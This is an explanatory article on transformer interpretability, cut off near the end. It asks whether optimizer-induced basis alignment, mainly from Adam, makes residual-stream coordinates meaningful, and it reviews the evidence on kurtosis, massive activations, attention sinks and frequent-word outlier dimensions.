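# Does the basis alignment created by the optimizer make residual-stream coordinates meaningful units for interpretability?

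## What is a residual coordinate, and why was it expected to mean nothing?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's entry in a table of embeddings. Each layer then computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that the model predicts are more likely to come next.

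The vector has d entries, from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. Each entry is a residual coordinate. Coordinates are among the easiest things to examine inside a language model, because the computer already stores them as plain numbers. One can record the 214th coordinate, for example, over a million tokens and look for a pattern. If such patterns were meaningful, interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes and how, would be much easier. Researchers have commonly assumed that they aren't, based on a short algebraic argument.

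### How layers read and write

Layers come in two kinds. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers (MLPs, for "multilayer perceptrons") process one token at a time. Both have the same kind of access to the residual stream. A layer multiplies the vector x by a matrix A, performs some nonlinear operation σ on the product, multiplies the outcome by a second matrix B, and adds that to the stream:

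x → x + B σ(A x)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and only carries results from earlier layers to later ones. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying by A and "writes" to it by adding the product with B. Each row of A is a direction along which the layer picks up a signal, and each column of B is a direction along which it adds one. These directions can point anywhere, and the formula treats coordinate 214 the same as every other coordinate.

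Unlike residual coordinates, MLP neurons are tied to their axes. Inside an MLP layer, σ acts separately on each entry of A x, and these entries are the MLP neurons. A simple choice of σ, called ReLU, replaces negative entries with zero, so it turns the inputs (2, −2) of two neurons into (2, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (2.83, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (2, −2). This differs from (2, 0), so the neurons' axes are part of what the network computes. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues counted MLP activations among the vectors with a "privileged basis" (a basis is a set of axes) and the residual stream among those without one. They wrote that looking at single coordinates of the stream doesn't really make sense.

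### Rotating the whole model

Let R be an orthogonal matrix that rotates d-dimensional space. Because RᵀR = I, R preserves all lengths and angles. Suppose someone changes every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream to match this rotation.

| Matrix | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | E | R E |
| Reading matrix of each layer | A | A Rᵀ |
| Writing matrix of each layer | B | R B |
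| Unembedding | U | U Rᵀ |

The embedding now puts R x into the stream in place of x. When a layer reads, it computes (A Rᵀ)(R x) = A x, because the two rotations cancel. The nonlinear step therefore receives exactly the numbers it received before, and it makes no difference that σ and R don't commute. The layer then writes R B σ(A x), and the stream becomes

R x + R B σ(A x) = R (x + B σ(A x)),

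which is the old stream, rotated. This repeats at every layer, and at the end (U Rᵀ)(R x) = U x, so all the scores come out the same. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, give the derivation in this form. The full theorem, bias terms included, comes from Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*. A single R has to serve the whole network, as *ARO* (2026) stresses, because all the layers add into the same vector.

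For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the first coordinate measures how French a text is, and the stream's current value is (2, 0). An MLP neuron with input weights (3, 0) takes the dot product and gets 6. Its output direction is (0, 1), so it adds (0, 6) to the stream, which becomes (2, 6). The unembedding row for some French word is also (0, 1), so that word's score is 6.

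Rotating everything by 45 degrees gives a second model. The stream now starts as (1.41, 1.41) and the neuron's reading weights become (2.12, 2.12), so their dot product is again 6. The neuron writes along (−0.71, 0.71), which changes the stream to (−2.83, 5.66). The unembedding row is now also (−0.71, 0.71), so the score is still 6. The two models give the same output for every input, but coordinate 1 detects French only in the first. In the second, both coordinates go up when the text is French, and neither detects anything in particular.

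### Normalization

Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the gain. The division depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves, so rotating before or after it gives the same result. Rotating before or after the gains generally gives different results, because they stretch the space along the coordinate axes. But the reading matrix A comes straight after the gains g, and A (diag(g) x) = (A diag(g)) x, so we can fold the gains into A, leave the normalization without any, and rotate freely. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision that uses the same rotations, assumes in its derivation that the normalization comes before each block. If a model instead applied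 gains to a layer's normalized output just before adding it to the stream, the symmetry would fail because no matrix would follow the gains to absorb them.

LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each of them. This removes the part of the vector that lies along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation will usually move that direction, so rotating the vector first can change what is lost. In the two-dimensional example, subtracting the mean turns (2, 0) into (1, −1), which keeps the French signal, but turns the rotated vector (1.41, 1.41) into (0, 0), which loses it. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the mean in advance, inside the embedding and every writing matrix. Nothing then enters the stream along the all-ones direction, so LayerNorm has no mean to remove and behaves like RMSNorm. Mean subtraction singles out a direction,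 but that direction makes the same angle with every axis, so it favours no coordinate over any other.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same conversion but lets R be a tall rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns. The resulting model is wider but computes the same function, so even the number of coordinates is partly a matter of choice.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether rounding matters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a 200-million-parameter model with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for all coordinates, multiplied its matrices by random rotations, and measured the loss again. The rotations tended to increase the loss from its baseline of about 3.02 nats, but by less than the difference between two training runs with different random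 seeds.

### Directions keep their meaning

The symmetry removes any special role from the axes, but it preserves the relationships between directions. If one layer writes along a certain direction and a later layer reads along a similar one, the rotation turns both and keeps the angle between them the same. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) uses the physics term "gauge" for a choice that is needed to write the model down but has no effect on the function. The orientation of the whole stream is a gauge in this sense, but the orientation of one part relative to another isn't. In five trained 12-layer models, Oskin turned only the vectors that attention mixes across tokens, by 10 degrees, toward the directions that the unembedding reads. This raised the next-token loss 64 times as much, on average, as a random turn of the same size.

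Most interpretability work on the residual stream looks for directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) spells out the working idea that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active. In the classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

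A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, a network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. This is called superposition. In one of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Wherever the two axes are drawn through the pentagon, each axis responds to at least four of the five features. A unit that responds to several unrelated properties is called polysemantic. Superposition seems likely in the residual stream, because the stream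 is narrow compared with what it has to carry. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the coordinates by about a hundred to one.

If features pointed in random directions, each feature would be spread across all the coordinates, with only a small part in each. A feature direction of length 1 has d entries whose squares add up to 1. In a random direction, all entries have the same expected size, so each square averages 1/d and a typical entry has size about 1/√d. The 200-million-parameter model had d = 1,280, so a typical entry would be about 0.028, and even the largest would almost never exceed 0.125.

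If the axes are arbitrary, the coordinates of a token's vector should look Gaussian (a bell curve), because the entries of a random direction behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, and sums of such draws are Gaussian too. Elhage and colleagues tested this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. When they applied a random rotation to their model's activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3.

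### Where the argument has a gap

The algebra shows that every trained model has infinitely many rotated versions that work equally well, but not which version training will produce. The conclusion that coordinates mean nothing therefore also assumes that training starts without a preferred set of axes and doesn't acquire one along the way. The first assumption is reasonable because initial weights are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian, and rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise describes the stream as having no rotational preference before training. The second assumption is about the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, so it can't be checked by examining the network's forward computation.

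If it fails, people say that the stream has a "privileged basis", a term with several meanings. Elhage and colleagues used it in 2021 for an architecture that encourages features to line up with the axes. Later writers use it for at least three different findings about a trained model.

One is the purely statistical sense, in which the native axes, the ones the model stores its weights in, look different from a random rotation of them. Kurtosis well above 3 is evidence that they do. This is the weakest sense, and the phrase is best reserved for it because it involves no claim about meaning. A coordinate that held the same enormous value on every token would raise the kurtosis but reveal nothing about the text. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out meaningful axes either. Elhage and colleagues point out that features aligned with the axes would also produce a kurtosis of 3 if their activations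 were Gaussian.

Whether the axes line up with interpretable properties, such as sentiment or grammatical number, is a separate question, and answering it requires an outside list of properties to compare them with. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that they line up. MLP neurons have one by construction and are still often polysemantic. But a polysemantic coordinate can still be meaningful. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, observe that a coordinate can respond to several things and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would. This is a much lower standard than requiring a coordinate to be "the French detector", and much of the apparent disagreement about residual coordinates comes from people using different standards.

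Another property is recurrence, which means that separately trained models end up with the same axes, though possibly in a different order. de Varda and colleagues call this convergence. One can test for it without interpreting the axes, by comparing how coordinates in two models respond to the same sentences. Recurrence and interpretability can occur separately. Two models might share an axis that responds to the same puzzling mixture of inputs, or one model might track grammatical number on a single coordinate while another spreads it over hundreds. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, there is no reason to expect their axes to match.

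The expectation had already failed on the statistical question by 2023. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate, which is hard to reconcile with each feature having 1/√d of its magnitude in every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues also found heavy tails in their own, smaller model, with kurtosis far above 3 in the native axes. They suspected that the main cause was Adam, the optimizer used to train the model.

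## How does the optimizer give some coordinates a special role?

Adam is a natural suspect because it treats every weight separately, and the computer stores the weights in one particular set of axes. All optimizers start from the gradient, a vector with one entry per weight that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by

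−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division gives each weight its own step size, and it also ties Adam to the axes.

### One step in two sets of axes

Suppose a model has two weights and its first gradient is (3, 1). Adam corrects its running averages for having started at zero, so after one step the average gradient, m, and the square root of the average squared gradient, √v, are both (3, 1). Adam divides m by √v to get (1, 1), so both weights move by the same amount although one gradient is three times the other. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again produces (1, 1), but rotating this back gives (1.41, 0), which points along (1, 0) instead of (1, 1). These figures leave out the learning rate and the minus sign.

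| | Gradient | Adam's step | Gradient descent's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Rotated axes | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Rotated axes, turned back | (3, 1) | (1.41, 0) | (3, 1) |

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) traces the difference to the squaring in v. Rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives different numbers from squaring first and then rotating.

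An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights and the loss function together simply rotates the whole training path. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof for gradient descent. Let w be the weights and f the loss. After a rotation R, the weights are R w, and the gradient of the rotated loss there is R ∇f(w). One step therefore leads to

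R w − η R ∇f(w) = R (w − η ∇f(w)),

which is the ordinary result, rotated. The same holds at every later step, and also with momentum, which only adds up past gradients.

This completes the symmetry argument for models trained with gradient descent. Since rotating the residual stream changes neither the loss nor the distribution of the initial weights, every rotated version of the trained model is equally likely, and the native axes can stand out only by chance. The argument requires the normalization to have a single gain for all coordinates. We can fold separate gains into the matrices after training, but during training they are weights, one per coordinate, and even gradient descent updates them along the axes.

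The property holds only for rotations. Attention layers compare tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix, and doubling one while halving the other doesn't change the model's predictions. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that gradient descent still trains the original and rescaled models differently.

Adam has a more limited symmetry. It is equivariant under signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. For example, swapping the entries of (3, 1) and then flipping the sign of the second gives (1, −3). Adam turns this into (1, −1), and undoing the flip and the swap gives (1, 1), the same step Adam takes for (3, 1). Adam can therefore favour the axes as a set, but nothing in its update rule favours coordinate 214 over coordinate 215.

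This predicts that chance determines which coordinates become unusual. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. When they trained a 51-million-parameter model twice with different random seeds, the largest coordinate was number 207 in one run and number 263 in the other. In three runs of Pythia-410m, from a family of open models with published training checkpoints, the top three coordinates did not overlap.

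Singh measured how quickly Adam's dependence on the axes shows up in a real network. Rotating the query and key matrices of an attention head together doesn't change what the model computes. Singh applied such rotations to one of two otherwise identical small transformers, then trained both on modular addition with the same data in the same order. With Adam, their outputs differed after the first step by about 10,000 times as much as in a control pair that started with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices were 56% apart. With gradient descent, the pair stayed as close as the control. The same was true with a version of Adam that divides all weights by one shared number, so the symmetry is broken by Adam's separate divisors rather than its momentum. Muon, a newer optimizer without separate divisors, is also rotation-equivariant.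 Because these rotations act inside the attention heads, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show its effect on the residual stream.

The optimizer's dependence on the choice of coordinates also appears outside transformers. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) studies a simple classification problem in which slightly rotating the data changes the linear classifier that adaptive optimizers like Adam learn. For almost all angles, that classifier is further from the best possible boundary than the one gradient descent finds.

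### What the kurtosis test detects

To find out whether Adam leaves a mark on the stream, researchers need a number that compares the native axes with arbitrary ones. Kurtosis does this by treating the d entries of one token's vector as a sample with mean μ:

kurtosis = mean((x − μ)⁴) / (mean((x − μ)²))²

They then average the result over many tokens. Because of the fourth power, a few large entries can dominate the result. For 1,280 draws from a standard Gaussian, the value is about 3, but adding 20 to one draw raises it to about 75.

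Features in random directions give a kurtosis of 3, the same as a Gaussian, because one can generate a random direction by drawing each entry independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length 1. This works because a vector drawn this way is equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true for most other distributions.

A randomly rotated model will have a kurtosis close to 3, whatever it has learned. After a random rotation, any vector, even one with a single nonzero entry, has an expected kurtosis of 3d/(d + 2) if we don't subtract the mean. For d = 1,280, this is 2.995. The rotated model is a useful check on the measurement, but only the kurtosis in the native axes is evidence about the model.

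### Ruling out normalization and rounding

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues made the first systematic search for a cause, using the 200-million-parameter model. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted the coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier dimensions out of 1,280, and the number increased through the layers.

LayerNorm does not seem to be the cause, since the version of the model with a single-gain RMSNorm performed just as well and had tails that were, if anything, heavier.

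Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another possible cause. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small value to a very large one can lose the small one. A model might therefore do better to keep large and small features in different coordinates. Rotating the finished model had barely changed its loss, which is evidence that rounding matters little in the forward pass, but rounding could still affect the gradients during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

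In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same rotation to what it reads from the stream and reverses it on what it writes. The layers therefore compute in one set of axes, and their results are added up in another. In exact arithmetic this is the ordinary model with a relabelled stream, so any systematic difference would have to come from rounding. The axes where the layers compute showed heavy tails much like the baseline's, while the stream's axes had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The tails follow the axes of the layers' weights, regardless of which axes the stream uses for addition.

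The "independent rotations" model uses a different random rotation for every read and every write, so no two layers share a set of axes. The kurtosis of the stream was again almost exactly 3. Even when measured in each layer's own axes, the stream had only small tails, mostly in the early layers. A single layer seems to produce little of the effect, and the large values seem to build up when many layers use the same axes, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the layers "colluding".

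Both models reached the same loss as the baseline, apart from slight differences within roughly the first billion tokens. The algebra predicts this for the shared rotation. The independent rotations are a harder test because they remove any common set of axes the layers could have used. If the model needed particular coordinates to carry particular information, these rotations should have raised its loss. The alignment therefore looks like a side effect of training at this scale. But a model that doesn't need meaningful coordinates may still develop them in ordinary training.

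Other rotations do hurt training. Maes and colleagues ran Adam in randomly rotated axes of the whole weight space of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which slowed training by 16%. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports significantly worse results for a rotated GPT-2. These rotations mix weights from different layers, which a rotation of the stream never does. When Maes and colleagues mixed only the weights that lead to the same output neuron, GPT-2 trained slightly better than normal. A stream rotation mixes weights this way in the matrices that read from the stream. In the matrices that write to the stream, it mixes weights that come from the same input neuron, which Maes and colleagues found slows Adam somewhat. So rotating the stream may hurt training in some settings, even though it didn't in the 200-million-parameter model.

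With LayerNorm and rounding ruled out, Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes. But Elhage and colleagues hadn't trained a model with another optimizer, and they allowed that a mechanism they hadn't identified might also contribute.

### Changing the optimizer

The direct test is to train the same model with gradient descent. Transformers learn slowly this way, so the first comparisons used small models. In 2024, a 12-million-parameter model trained with Adam on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, reached an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the Gaussian's value of 3) above 100. The same model trained using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum stayed at about 0 throughout. It needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so the difference can't be due to how well the two models had learned to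 predict text.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison with 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models and introduces another optimizer, OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, does Adam's averaging and dividing in the rotated axes, and rotates the resulting step back before changing the weights. OrthoAdam still has separate step sizes, but they apply to axes unrelated to the model's own.

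| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam's division, no momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is the most informative case because it keeps nearly all of Adam's performance but loses the heavy tails. Adaptive step sizes produce heavy tails when they operate in the axes that the layers share, but evidently not in every set of axes.

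But this result depends on the architecture. All the models in the table use a single normalization gain and a modified softmax. Ordinary softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so every head has to attend to something. The modified version lets the sum fall below 1. When Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with separate gains in RMSNorm, the kurtosis rose to 381, which is understandable because the gains act along the native axes. With ordinary softmax it was 323, which is harder to explain because softmax acts on attention scores, and rotating the stream doesn't change those.

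For their larger GPT-2 models, they changed the optimizer and the softmax together. At 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis on all tokens after the first fell from 352 to 3.0, with no loss of performance. They also tried each change separately in a 130-million-parameter Llama 2 model. OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis at about 170, the modified softmax alone gave 181, and the two together gave 6.9. Adam's choice of axes is clearly an important cause of high kurtosis, but removing that cause isn't always enough.

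He, Noci and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view using a different method in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They compared AdamW, the common variant of Adam with weight decay, with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated axes calculated from past gradients. Their version of kurtosis first averages each coordinate's size over many inputs and equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large, so their numbers aren't comparable with those above. In a 125-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW to SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved perplexity. Keeping AdamW but redesigning the layers to work without the usual normalization cut kurtosis to 12.0, and making both changes cut it to 1.2.

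He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization before each layer and per-coordinate step sizes. This is compatible with the earlier LayerNorm test, because normalization with a shared gain treats all axes the same but could still amplify basis alignment that the optimizer creates.

The evidence that Adam causes heavy-tailed coordinates is therefore strong, but none of these experiments compared the coordinates with properties of the text, so we can't tell from them whether the coordinates carry content. Kaul and colleagues hypothesize that outlier coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature, since the same ones are large for every input. This hypothesis concerns only the outliers. The hundreds of ordinary coordinates hardly affect the kurtosis, so we can't tell from the numbers above whether they are informative or arbitrary.

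### Why would activity gather on the axes?

Adam's first step should produce light tails, so the heavy ones have to build up later. In the worked example, Adam turned (3, 1) into (1, 1), which spreads the change more evenly over the coordinates. A vector with equal numbers of +1s and −1s has a kurtosis of 1, well below the Gaussian's 3.

One possible reason is that Adam's steps depend much more on how consistent a gradient is than on how large it is. A weight whose gradient is 0.001 at every step has m/√v = 1 and moves by the full learning rate, while a weight whose gradient switches randomly between +1 and −1 has m near zero and barely moves. A weak but steady push on one coordinate can therefore add up to a large change.

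McClendon and colleagues found evidence that Adam helps keep some coordinates large in Pythia-410m. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a coordinate can stay large only if the gradients keep increasing the weights that write to it. The raw gradients were far too weak to offset the decay, with a relative growth rate of around 0.0001 against a decay rate of 0.01. After Adam divided each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, the growth rate for the large coordinates exceeded the decay rate, while the growth rate for randomly chosen coordinates stayed close to zero. This helps explain how large coordinates last, but not which ones do, because coordinates that later collapsed had received about as much support as those that stayed large.

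The selection seems to happen early. In Pythia-410m, the final top three coordinates were already in the lead by about step 4,000 of 143,000. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) found that AdamW's squared-gradient averages for each residual coordinate were strongly correlated between the inputs of attention layers and those of MLP layers at step 800, but hardly at all by step 10,000. If these averages lead the layers to favour the same coordinates, this most likely happens in the first few thousand steps, though that is a guess because it combines findings from separate studies.

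Ordinary coordinates may gain their special role later in training than outlier coordinates do. de Varda and colleagues compared separately trained Pythia models and found that, at initialization, native coordinates matched across models barely better than randomly rotated ones. This advantage grew during training, with the largest increase after about step 30,000. The outliers in Pythia-410m had long been in place by then, so the same explanation may not account for both the outliers and the ordinary coordinates.

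de Varda and colleagues name Adam as only one possible source of this later alignment, and they propose a route that they haven't tested. The nonlinearity ties MLP neurons to their axes, and Adam separately scales each weight that carries a neuron's output to a residual coordinate. A coordinate that receives most of its input from a few neurons could then respond to the same things as they do. If so, ordinary coordinates would get whatever meaning they have from MLP neurons, and a model could have informative coordinates even if its outliers meant nothing.

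## What do the few very large coordinates do?

The largest coordinates are the easiest to study, and researchers have proposed several functions for them. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing outlier dimensions with massive activations. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large for most inputs. A massive activation is a huge value at only a few tokens, such as the first one in a text, in a coordinate that can have ordinary values at all other tokens.

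Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median size in that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest average about 2,557 and −1,507, against a median size of about 0.2. The model's massive values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Dettmers's definition of an outlier dimension requires a coordinate to be large across many tokens and layers. LLaMA2-7B has 10 such dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them held massive activations.

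The two phenomena also occur at different depths. Massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer and fade in the last few. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues found that outlier dimensions are usually most numerous in the last layer, where their models had no massive activations. But the two are not fully separate in GPT-2, where Kaul and colleagues found coordinates that are large at every position and most extreme at the first.

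### Massive activations and the first token

When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm, but that is a weak control because those values are about 10,000 times smaller. A more informative test set the massive activations to their average values, which left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy on five other tasks almost unchanged. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but not on whether they vary with the text.

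Normalization helps explain how a constant can be useful. Suppose one token has the values 2,500 and −1,500 in two of its 4,096 coordinates and about 0.2 in the rest. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, about 45.6, which gives 55, −33 and 0.004. A token with 800 and −480 in the same two coordinates also ends up with 55 and −33. The remaining coordinates are close to zero for both tokens, so the next attention layer receives nearly the same vector from each.

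Many attention heads give such tokens, called "attention sinks", most of their attention by default when no other token is relevant. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that the sinks contribute nearly the same vector to every later token, like a constant bias. When they gave each head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value to serve as this bias, the model performed equally well and had no massive activations. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), describes a variation in which an explicit scaling factor that depends on the context removed both the outliers and the sinks. That suggests the coordinate acts more like a scaling factor than a constant bias, but it doesn't represent anything the text is about under either explanation.

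Sinks don't depend on massive activations, although the experiments above suggested that they do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalization. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are across attention heads.

| Normalization | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
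|---|---|---|---|
| Before each layer (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each layer | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| After each layer, and before it only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| None; a function squashes each coordinate separately | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Attention sinks remained in every model, so massive activations are only one way to produce them. Larger activations also don't imply a higher sink ratio. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275 while the sink ratio fell to 33.8%.

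*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Vemula gave models a second, protected stream that holds only what the output reads, to test whether massive activations arise because one vector has to hold both intermediate results and the output. The first-token outlier formed again in the protected stream, which Vemula interprets as a sign that it is functional. But Vemula changed where the output reads from, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalization, so massive activations could well be useful in the standard design and unnecessary in another.

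The results also vary between existing models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three most extreme coordinates at a fixed value, at every token and between all layers. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 0.55 in GPT-2, and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. The loss rose sharply in all three models, from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2. Fixing three random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18, but those coordinates were again far smaller. Because Li's intervention covers every token, it also removes anything the extreme coordinates do away from the sink, which may explain why the loss rose so much in GPT-2 and Pythia even though their sinks remained. Li tested only eight sequences.

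### Is it the coordinate or the direction?

In McClendon and colleagues' 51-million-parameter model, the biggest coordinate did not look special once they controlled for the size of the change. They enlarged either the biggest coordinate alone or the top 16 together, raising the token's root mean square by the same amount in both cases, and then resumed training. Training removed 73% of the excess from the biggest coordinate and 71% from the top 16. The biggest coordinate had looked special earlier because training corrected a small random coordinate by only about 20%, but that comparison did not match the size of the change.

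The large coordinates are also partly redundant. At step 16,000 of Pythia-410m's training, removing one of the three coordinates that later dominate lowered attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Testing them one at a time would therefore underestimate each one's contribution.

Another proposed role for the large coordinates matters only during training. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), a token that many later tokens attend to also collects large gradients, and massive activations limit these because normalization divides the gradient by the token's root mean square. McClendon and colleagues tested this relationship by removing large coordinates one by one, and the gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant, between 0.89 and 0.95. This role therefore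 requires a long vector, but the length doesn't have to come from a large coordinate.

Much the same is true of the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to one or two early MLP layers, which produce them when a token's vector points in a trigger direction. The affected coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, rise together and keep almost fixed ratios. In effect, the layers add one fixed vector, and most of its length happens to lie along a few axes. If we rotated the two tokens' vectors in the worked example, their large values would spread over all 4,096 coordinates, but normalization would still make the vectors nearly identical.

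A token's content has little effect on whether it produces massive activations. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced them when placed first.

### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

The function of outlier dimensions in the last layer is easier to describe. Macocco and colleagues had eight models predict the next token after each of 50,000 passages of 100 words. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median value across the passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Then they set the outliers to zero.

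| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy: full model | Accuracy: outliers removed | Different tokens predicted: full model | Different tokens predicted: outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
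| OPT-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Predictions from Pythia, Llama and Qwen became less accurate and more varied because the models stopped favouring common words. Mistral-7b and OLMo2-13b, which aren't in the table, showed the same changes. The other three models didn't, so the very large coordinates commonly, but not always, make a model favour frequent words.

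As a control, the researchers removed an equal number of random coordinates, which changed almost nothing. These were much smaller than the outliers, whose average size was at least eight standard deviations above the mean, so removing the outliers may have reduced accuracy partly because it removed more of the vector. The difference in size is less able to explain the shift in vocabulary. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia-12b, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the", and was still right 4.7% of the time. When they kept 36 random coordinates, it predicted about 7,250 different tokens and was right less than 0.1% of the time.

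The outliers act almost like a constant. In Pythia-12b, they add roughly as much to the score of a favoured word as the other 5,084 coordinates combined, and they keep adding it even when the word would be wrong. When the model predicts "States", for example, the outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", and the remaining coordinates have to outweigh them.

But Pythia-12b was already predicting frequent words like "the", "and" and "of" too often at step 500 of training, when it had only one outlier dimension and removing it made no difference. Dozens of outliers appeared around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them didn't reduce accuracy much until later. The outliers seem to have replaced some earlier mechanism that favoured frequent words.

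Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, offer a candidate for that something. They looked for a direction d whose product with the unembedding matrix W reproduces how often each token occurs in ordinary text:

softmax(W d) ≈ token frequencies

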